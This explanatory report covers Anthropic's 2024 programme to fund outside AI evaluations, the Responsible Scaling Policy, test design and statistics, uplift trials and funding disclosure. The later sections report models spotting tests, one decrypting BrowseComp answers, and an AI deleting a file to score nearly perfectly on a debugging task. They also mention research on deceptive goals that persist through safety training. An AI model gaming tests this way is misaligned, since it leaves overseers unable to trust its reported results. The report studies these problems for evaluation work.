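# Anthropic's 2024 initiative to fund third-party model evaluations

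## What did Anthropic announce in July 2024, and why?

On 1 July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, offered to pay outside organisations to build tests of what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists three areas the company wanted to fund: tests for the danger levels in its safety policy, broader measures of capability and safety, and tools that make tests easier to build. Anthropic invited proposals from anyone with a suitable idea and named no total budget.

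### Building a test, running it and judging the result

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, with a defined scoring method. One of the simplest is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a collection of multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks, from mathematics to history and law. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. MMLU is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model, that people use to compare models. Other evaluations have no fixed question set. For example, a researcher can give half of a group of volunteers access to a model and see whether they do better at a laboratory task than the other half.

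Even MMLU is less simple than it looks. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* reported that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a stray space, could shift a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some AI companies used prompting methods that raise the score and others did not, so published MMLU scores might not be comparable. A few questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, or had no correct answer. Because MMLU is so widely used, a model may well have been trained on its questions.

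Building such a test, running it and deciding what the score means are separate jobs. An evaluation developer builds tests, regardless of who runs them later. An evaluator runs tests, or reviews the evidence from them, and reaches a judgement about a model or a company. For instance, academic researchers wrote MMLU, but AI companies routinely run it on their own models and publish the scores. "Third-party" in the title of Anthropic's announcement refers only to building tests. The company offered to fund tests that outsiders would develop, but did not offer to hand over running them or judging the results.

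### The policy that needed the tests

Anthropic had a particular use for these tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safety and security measures it must have in place to the capabilities of its models. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and version 1.0 was still in force when the company announced the initiative. It deals with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

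The policy centres on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are no real help to an attacker. For example, an ASL-2 model might produce information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful.

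ASL-3 was the level that mattered in 2024. A model would reach it by meeting either of two conditions, immediately or after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. The first was substantially raising the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The second was showing early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate over a list of tasks. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 or any higher level, but it promised to define ASL-4, and to have tests that would give warning of it, before it trained any ASL-3 model.

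Anthropic was to pause training if a test showed that a model was close to ASL-3 and the ASL-3 security measures were not ready. Anthropic (2026) later called this kind of promise an if-then commitment. Engineers can build the safeguards that make up the "then" half, but the "if" half depends on a sound test. If nobody has a sound test of whether a model can help an amateur produce a pathogen, for example, nobody can tell when the condition holds, and the company must either carry on without the safeguards or adopt them on the mere suspicion that they are needed.

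Version 1.0 of the policy set demanding requirements for testing. A model gains abilities during training, but serious testing takes too long to do continuously, so Anthropic undertook to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in training methods. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company meant the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning level and the real danger. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one check and its effective compute had grown fourfold by the next, the second check would trigger the warning with a factor of about 1.5 still to spare.

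That arithmetic holds only if someone can build a test that triggers at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger starts. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also run some tests without standard methods for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and had finished one round three days late. The company judged that these shortfalls posed at most a minimal risk to safety. The problem with the margin matters much more than the three-day delay, because the margin was the stated reason why training could safely continue between tests.

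Another problem is that Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a test of weapons knowledge by refusing to give answers it knows. Someone who stole the model could train the refusals away for well under 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to measure the underlying ability. It acknowledged that the whole field was "still a nascent area of research" and said it would welcome other people's work.

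### How the policy has changed since

Anthropic has revised the RSP repeatedly since July 2024, and most of the large changes concern what it expects tests to show. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue, from the best available evidence, that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. That version also redefined "ASL" as a set of safeguards instead of a class of model. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below.

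Two months later, Anthropic used ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 (announcement date from Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). These included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed the protections. It adopted them as a precaution, partly to gain practice before they became necessary.

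Under the early versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises them, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic keeps the term "ASL" only for the protections its existing models already have. For more capable models, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and it publishes its own assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months.

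Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite included weak tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and the company could not say whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. By Anthropic's own account, the shortage it had offered money to relieve in 2024 still existed in 2026.

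### Why good tests were scarce

Anthropic gave two general reasons for the initiative in the announcement: good safety evaluations are hard to develop, and "the demand is outpacing the supply". It gave no figures for either. The evidence for the first is mostly in the October 2023 post, much of which lists problems the company had testing its own models.

One of these stories concerns the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups. Scores run from 1 (strong stereotyping) to −1 (strong bias in the opposite direction), and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the researchers thought they had made progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who by then worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions, and it turned out that they weren't. As Anthropic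 put it, the results were technically unbiased and completely useless. A weapons test has the same problem if a model "fails" by refusing to answer, and the stakes there are much higher.

BBQ also took a lot of work. Eight people put in about two person-years over six months to build it. Anthropic spent months comparing it with similar tests before trusting it, and one of its best engineers needed a full week to get it running. A layperson can understand BBQ's subject, everyday social prejudice, but tests of national security threats need specialists, some with security clearances. Those with clearances may not be free to tell the company everything they find.

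Outside tests alone did not solve the problem. BIG-bench contained 204 evaluations from more than 450 authors, but Anthropic struggled to install it, could not run all of it in a reasonable time, found bugs, and gave up. Stanford ran its own project, HELM, which saved Anthropic a lot of engineering. But the Stanford team prompted every company's model in the same way, and Claude sometimes behaved oddly outside the format it was trained on, so its scores were misleading. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR, examined Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves. This took full-time help from Anthropic staff. The Center also kept details of its method to itself, as auditors usually do, so Anthropic did not see how its staff could have helped bring out more of the model's abilities until it read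 the final report.

These episodes help explain much of the 2024 announcement, including its request for tests that run on existing systems with little setup. They are one company's experience, and Anthropic chose which ones to tell. But several are embarrassing to the company, so readers have little reason to think it exaggerated.

Anthropic's criticism of existing tests was specifically about cybersecurity evaluations, which it found were often too simple or had solutions available online. If a test is so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks, the score can't distinguish a merely good model from one that could help a sophisticated attacker, and if the solution is online, the model may be reciting it. More generally, Anthropic observed that when models did well on safety tests, experts had usually concluded that a high score on that version of the test was not enough to worry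 them. This is a problem for a policy built on thresholds, because a threshold is of little use if people explain away the result each time a model crosses it.

### The company's need and the wider benefit

Anthropic had also been arguing for outside testing as public policy. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024), the company wrote that its own RSP was insufficient because it relied on the decisions of a single private company. It expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing before developers could widely deploy AI models. A working system would need tests that people broadly trust, and legitimate outside bodies to administer them and audit the companies' own procedures. Anthropic wanted governments to pay for much of this, and had already asked them in October 2023 to fund research on evaluation.

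In July, Anthropic offered to fund the tests but did not change who administers them. It had said in March that it had already hired outside firms to build tests, including Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The July initiative was new in letting anyone apply.

The announcement gives two reasons for the initiative, and the first, Anthropic's own need for tests, is well documented. The company had committed to detecting ASL-3 and to having tests for ASL-4 ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and it asked applicants for tests difficult enough to be relevant to those two levels. Anthropic also hoped to benefit others, writing that its investment was meant to "elevate the entire field of AI safety". The same work can serve both purposes, since a sound test of whether a model helps a novice make a weapon would be as useful to another AI company, or to a government, as to Anthropic.

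But others benefit only if they can use the test, and Anthropic did not say in the announcement who would own the results or whether its competitors could run the tests. It also asked for tests that were not in models' training data, and for hacking challenges without public solutions. Publishing a test in full would help the rest of the field most at first, but the next models would then be more likely to have been trained on the answers.

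## Which evaluations did Anthropic ask for?

### Tests for the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's requests for tests of its AI Safety Levels were the ones closest to its safety policy. They covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, model autonomy, other national security risks, social manipulation and misalignment. Anthropic also explained why several of these are hard to test.

Anthropic asked for tests of whether a model could assist with cyberattacks, or carry them out alone, at close to the level of "advanced persistent threat" groups. These are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who break into a network and stay there. The tests were to cover finding weaknesses in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving between machines inside a network. Anthropic suggested new capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of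 text.

Anthropic asked for CBRN tests that measure whether a model can greatly improve a person's ability, expert or not, to work towards making CBRN weapons, and whether it can design new threats worse than existing ones. Anthropic said the real risk was difficult to measure. An attacker has to complete many steps, some far harder than others, so a high score means little if the model helps only with the easy ones. Anthropic therefore asked applicants to focus on "uplift bottlenecks", the points where people get stuck.

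Anthropic asked for three kinds of model autonomy evaluations. The first would compare a model's skill at AI research and development with that of junior, median and expert engineers. The second would test whether a model could obtain money and computing power or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. The third would cover other advanced autonomous behaviour, for which Anthropic referred applicants to its own policy and to a public set of tasks from METR.

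For other national security risks, Anthropic did not specify which abilities to test, because the subject is sensitive. It instead asked applicants to describe in detail how different attackers might misuse a model, and to link each scenario to something measurable.

Anthropic named two difficulties in evaluating social manipulation, which covers disinformation and other uses of persuasion. Evaluators first need a convincing theory of how a persuasive model would make the world more dangerous than it already is, and then a test that isolates the model's own contribution. People already produce propaganda without AI, so a model that can write a persuasive message would not necessarily change more minds than a human writer.

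The misalignment request followed from Anthropic's own research, which had found that models can, in some circumstances, learn dangerous goals, keep them through safety training and deceive people about their actions. The company wanted tests to monitor for deception sophisticated enough to get around an organisation's security. These tests are unusual among the six because they concern both what a model can do and what it would choose to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

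### Broader measures and better tools

Outside the safety levels, Anthropic's largest request was for science evaluations. It wanted tens of thousands of new questions and tasks that would challenge even graduate students. It considered Google-Proof Q&A (GPQA), a set of hard science questions, a strong foundation, but also wanted to test whether models could combine findings from several fields, propose hypotheses, work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and complete a research project from start to finish. It also asked for tests of tacit knowledge that people learn only by apprenticeship in a laboratory, which is hard to put into a written question.

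Another group of tests concerned classifiers, the programs that screen a model's output for harmful content. These classifiers have to catch dangerous CBRN material and attempts to automate cyberattacks, but they also have to distinguish information that has both peaceful and harmful uses from information that doesn't. A classifier that blocked all of virology would catch every dangerous answer about viruses but also block harmless ones that virologists need, so a test has to count false alarms as well as misses.

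Anthropic also asked for capability tests in more languages, since most of the world's languages had none. It also wanted rigorous measures of AI's effects on society, including discrimination, homogenisation, economic impact, over-reliance on AI and emotional attachment to it.

Writing a good test takes knowledge of the subject, programming skill and experience with AI, and few people have all three. Anthropic therefore offered to fund platforms where, for example, a virologist who cannot program could write a test, get feedback on whether it was sound, and export it in a usable format.

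Anthropic also wanted large datasets, from many fields, for testing how well AI models mark answers. Each question would come with several sample answers, the correct score for each answer, and the marking scheme behind the scores. Marking is another bottleneck because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly, but someone has to read an essay or a research plan. An AI model can do that reading if developers know that it marks well.

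### Ten principles for a good test

The announcement also lists ten principles that Anthropic learned by trial and error. Several are about whether a high score reflects real ability. The test should be hard enough to be relevant to ASL-3 or ASL-4, or to human experts. Where possible, the model should not have seen the questions in training, because otherwise the test may measure memory. Subject experts should write or review any test of expert performance. Having experts take the test often helps too, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether specialists get 40% or 95%.

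A model's ability may be real but not dangerous, so Anthropic asked for realistic threat modelling, meaning that a high score should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from carrying out a task, so Anthropic encouraged other formats, such as tasks that require a working program or trials with human participants.

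Other principles are practical. A test should run automatically on existing systems, since a company may need to repeat it for every new model. Developers should document how they built it and where it might mislead. Before writing thousands of questions, they should write one to five, run a model on them and read everything it writes, because this often shows that the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

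Finally, Anthropic preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 questions to tests with 100, other things being equal, because longer tests give more precise scores. If a model would get half of all possible questions on a subject right, its score on a given test will still differ from 50% by luck. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of questions. It is 5 percentage points with 100 questions, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the model could easily score anything from 40% to 60% on the 100-question test, which is too imprecise for a threshold at 55%.

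The formula assumes that the questions are independent. A thousand slight variations on ten questions are worth much less than a thousand separate questions. Adding questions also doesn't reduce errors that affect the whole test. If relabelling the answer options moves a score by 5 points, as Anthropic had found with MMLU, it will probably still do so with 10,000 questions. Anthropic acknowledged that small, high-quality tests were valuable too.

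### Why uplift trials need so many people

Uplift trials compare people working with and without an AI model. Anthropic hoped to run them regularly, with thousands of participants. It offered to support software for running the trials and networks of people motivated enough to take the tasks seriously.

The numbers follow from similar arithmetic. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task without the model and 30% succeed with it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

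n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, this gives about 290 people per group. For a rise from 20% to 25%, it gives about 1,100, or 2,200 in all, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Even 290 participants may be too few for safety studies. Researchers in medicine or psychology often worry most about false alarms, but in safety work it is worse to miss a real danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a statistical power of at least 95% in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which would raise the number of participants to about 480. They judge that the existing company studies, including Anthropic's, had too few participants and lacked necessary control conditions. They also advise testing the AI alone,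 to see whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

### A trial in a working laboratory

In the summer of 2025, separately from Anthropic's initiative, a research organisation called Active Site ran a large uplift trial in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Packard Foundation also gave a grant. Staff of Anthropic and five other technology companies helped with the design and operations, but the funders had no authority over either.

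*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher or written procedure. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

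The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign of uplift. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that gap could plausibly be due to chance.

The results don't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. By the formula above, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore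 quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for those novices using those models. More experienced users or later models could do better.

The results look very different when the work is done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than the people using them, which supports testing the AI by itself. In the laboratory, by contrast, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. This is good evidence for Anthropic's warning about bottlenecks, because a written test could have missed the steps on which most of the novices failed.

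The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), where one of the trial's senior authors worked. At that rate, 2,200 participants would cost about $27 million, although some expenses, such as designing the tasks, would not grow with the number of participants. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so it could not have guided decisions about releasing any of them. METR suggests running perhaps two such trials a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Trials with thousands of people seem much more feasible for tasks done at a computer.

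### How the principles have held up

Later guidance mostly agrees with Anthropic's list but makes some important additions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) also asks for realistic tasks, clear levels of difficulty and questions from outside the training data. The paper reports a case that supports the advice to read what the model writes. An AI system had a debugging task, and its score depended on reproducing the contents of a certain file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

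Unlike Anthropic, Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the test is supposed to inform. They then work out the threat, the abilities it requires and the level at which each becomes dangerous before designing the test. They recommend that experts agree on that level in advance, because arguing about it once the results are in is much worse. Anthropic's list has no such rule, which is a serious omission given Anthropic's complaint that experts explained away high scores. Gekker and colleagues also recommend giving credit for partial success, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show that a model got 90% of the way. Their advice comes from experience in cybersecurity, and they have not tested it experimentally.

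Nine countries and the European Union, working together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, have since published their own guidance. *Best Practice* advises calculating how many questions a test needs, instead of simply preferring more, and checking AI markers against human ones on a sample of answers. Unlike Anthropic's principles, it also covers reporting the uncertainty of every result and elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For elicitation, it advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another. Anthropic itself had trouble with elicitation in the first year of its policy. The guide is for people running existing automated tests, and excludes building new ones and uplift trials, which were much of what Anthropic wanted to fund.

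Documentation has also become more specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company's report on tests of chemical and biological abilities should contain, including the number of questions, the marking method, how humans performed, and which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the paper suggests showing it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

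### Models that recognise a test

The 2024 principles do not address the possibility that a model might realise it is being tested, though Anthropic was already aware of it. Earlier that year, the company had described how Claude 3 Opus, in the middle of a task, speculated that someone had inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention.

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of the two. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These results measure what models can recognise when asked, and models may notice less when nobody asks.

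Some models say unprompted that they might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave models simulated jobs as research assistants, with opportunities to sabotage work on AI safety. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic now looks for this inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the behavioural audits, the evidence suggested that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figures do not show how much the model's behaviour changed,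 or in which direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that in one set of safety tests at OpenAI, all six models did worse than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models behave well only while someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, and a correct description had the opposite effect to a false one. A safety test can therefore make a model look worse than it is as well as better, and correcting for this requires knowing what the model treats as the test's purpose.

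Tests of ability can also fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Keeping questions out of the training data, as the 2024 principles advise, does not stop a model from looking up the answers during the test.

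Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. Souly and colleagues imitated a real programming tool so closely that, on ordinary tasks, models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use. When a task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell it was a test. This may be unavoidable, because such chances are rare in real work and their presence suggests a test. The same problem is likely to affect many of the misalignment tests that Anthropic asked for.

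## How did organisations apply, and who was funded?

### From application form to finished test

Anthropic asked organisations to apply through an online form. It said it would review proposals as they arrived, follow up on those it selected, and offer funding suited to each project's needs and stage. It expected a test to need several rounds of revision, and offered developers direct contact with its specialists. These included the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, the Finetuning team, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training, and the Trust & Safety team, which deals with misuse. Such contact could have prevented the trouble Anthropic had with the Alignment Research Center, when Anthropic's staff learned only from the final report how they could have helped.

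The technology news site The Stack quoted parts of the application page in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. A successful applicant would first produce a "rapid pilot proof-of-concept" within a few weeks. If the pilot went well, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. Such letters usually don't oblige anyone to buy, so a developer could finish a test and still have no sale.

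Anthropic also told applicants that they could share or sell their work, including to governments and other laboratories focused on AI safety. But a developer who has sold a finished test may not be free to sell it again, and The Stack could not tell whether Anthropic meant to absorb successful projects or encourage a wider market. It asked the company, but the article includes no reply.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) and BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) report that Anthropic had a full-time coordinator for the programme and might invest in or acquire promising projects. Neither detail is in the announcement. The two trade articles appeared four days apart and describe these points so similarly that they may share a source. The mention of acquisitions could also be a loose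 paraphrase of the letter of intent, which was about buying a test.

In the announcement, Anthropic did not give a budget, grant sizes or a closing date, and its ten principles were the only criteria it gave for choosing between proposals. It also did not specify who would own finished tests or whether a developer could publish Claude's scores. The page still invited applications in October 2026, but Anthropic may no longer have been reading them.

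### No confirmed recipients

No organisation is publicly confirmed to have received money from the initiative. Anthropic has not named a recipient on the announcement page, and no organisation appears to have said publicly that it received a grant. In a July 2026 update on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic listed the launch of the initiative among its contributions to testing standards. It also wrote that it "may fund third-party evaluations", but neither statement shows that it paid anyone.

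Anthropic does disclose some grant amounts. In the same update, it said its research grants on the economic effects of AI were $10,000 to $50,000 each in the programme's first year, and its partnership with the Gates Foundation was worth $200 million.

Acknowledgements in research papers show support from Anthropic, but through routes other than the 2024 initiative. *YourBench* (2025), a tool for making custom evaluation sets, resembles what Anthropic had asked for, but it used credits from the company's External Researcher Access Program, which is separate from the initiative. Anthropic also provided most of the computing power for *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for three of the researchers and part of the computing. The paper's funding statement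 does not mention the initiative.

If the initiative had funded many academic papers, some of them would probably have acknowledged it. The lack of acknowledgements is much weaker evidence about companies that build confidential tests under contract, because they often publish nothing.

### Outside tests that Anthropic used

Some of those confidential tests appear in system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published almost 11 months after the initiative began, describes several tests that outside organisations built or helped to build. The company did not say who paid for the ones in this table.

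| Test | Outside developer | Size | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | 2 tasks | 0.83 and 0.72, where a score above 0.8 pointed to ASL-3 |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Deloitte | 33 questions | Beat experts on 17; the threshold was 27 |
| Evading DNA screening | SecureBio | 10 pathogens | No design was both workable and able to evade screening |
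| Creative biology | SecureBio | Not stated | 0.45; SecureBio expected experts to score about 0.10 |
| Computational biology | Faculty.ai | 6 tasks | Clearly below the level of concern on 4 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Carnegie Mellon University | 3 networks of 25–50 machines | Generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

These tests are close to what Anthropic had requested, but it is doubtful that Deloitte's questions came from the initiative. Novices, intermediates and experts answered them in the summer of 2024 to provide human scores for comparison, so Deloitte had probably started writing them before the July announcement. Anthropic had also been hiring outside firms to build tests before it invited open applications.

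The tests had some of the faults that Anthropic had warned applicants about. With 33 questions, the standard error on a score of 17 is about three questions, so that score was not meaningfully different from the earlier models' 18. Anthropic also considered the human marking unreliable. In some of the computational biology tasks, models could get very high scores by finding or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis. SecureBio's creative biology questions had no clear passing score, and Anthropic treated them only as weak evidence.

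Anthropic did say that it paid for some other work, including a trial of whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with participants contracted from the companies SepalAI and Mercor. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan, and Deloitte marked the results. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only basic internet resources, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk.

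Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If they were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Errors that large in both groups are unlikely, but the trial was too small to establish which side of either threshold the model was on. It was also far smaller than the trials Anthropic had in mind for the initiative, and Anthropic did not link the trial to the initiative. Anthropic wrote that it had also funded longer studies of hands-on laboratory skills, but did not name them or say who ran them.

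Other organisations have tested Anthropic's models, but this is not evidence that they received grants under the initiative to build tests. The US and UK governments' AI institutes both tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks under a formal partnership since February 2024, and shares only high-level results with the company. METR has also tested Anthropic's models.

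### What outsiders cannot judge

No recipients have been confirmed, so outsiders can't tell how many projects the initiative funded, if any, or which of the requested areas received money. They also can't tell whether a funded test contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Other scientists can't check the quality of any funded tests without knowing which ones they are. When an expert comments on Anthropic's safety testing, readers may not know whether the company has paid that expert's organisation.

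Anthropic has good reasons to keep the contents of some tests secret, since detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. Those reasons apply much less to developers' names or grant sizes. A more ordinary explanation is that the initiative became part of the company's normal purchasing. The letter of intent is indirect evidence for this, and companies rarely announce their purchases, but there is no direct evidence.

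### What other funders disclose

The AI Safety Fund shows how much a funder can reveal about sensitive tests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently, and both the awards and the research results were to be published. The fund supported work only on models that companies had already released.

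The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, and the titles of their projects. Together they received more than $5 million, though the Forum did not state the individual amounts. Three of the recipients, SecureBio, Faculty AI and FutureHouse, also built tests that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. A small group of specialist organisations works with several funders, so the naming of an organisation in a system card does not show who paid for its test.

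SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Human experts scored 22.1% on average. Claude Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 both scored higher, so Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer useful for telling strong models apart. Anthropic had indirectly supported the test by contributing to the fund, but the fund predated the initiative.

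The fund also supported a bacterial benchmark by Nemesys Insights, with about 1,000 prompts covering the steps towards a biological threat. The Forum announced the benchmark's developer, purpose and size while the material was still under review to determine whether it was safe to release. Anthropic could have disclosed the same details about its recipients' evaluations without publishing the questions.

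Open Philanthropy disclosed even more about its grants. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It then published grants of $2,937,000 to Stanford University for a benchmark of cyberattack skills, $2,077,350 to New York University for a similar project, and $863,143 to Princeton University for a benchmark of AI research and development. Benchmarks from this call were soon in use. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* cites LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, as examples that the US and UK institutes used to test models before release. Anthropic also used both to test Claude Opus 4.

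A second call, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was open to anyone until 1 April 2025 and offered grants of between $200,000 and $5 million. Applicants would spend about an hour on an expression of interest and, if it succeeded, usually two to six hours on a full proposal. The funder aimed to reply within three weeks at each stage. It also published lists of the criteria a benchmark had to meet and those that were merely desirable. Benchmark developers had to keep a representative set of questions private and compare models' scores on the private and public sets, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them before. Other researchers can study the public questions while the private ones still provide a check on memorisation.

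Anthropic published much more information about a later programme. In 2026 it offered $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, such as how a chatbot responds to someone in a mental health crisis. Anthropic set a deadline of 21 September and promised grantees direct funding, access to its models and technical support. It said they would "work fully independently" and publish their tests as open source for any developer to use. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, reported that grants would typically be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so the $5 million would fund about three to ten teams.

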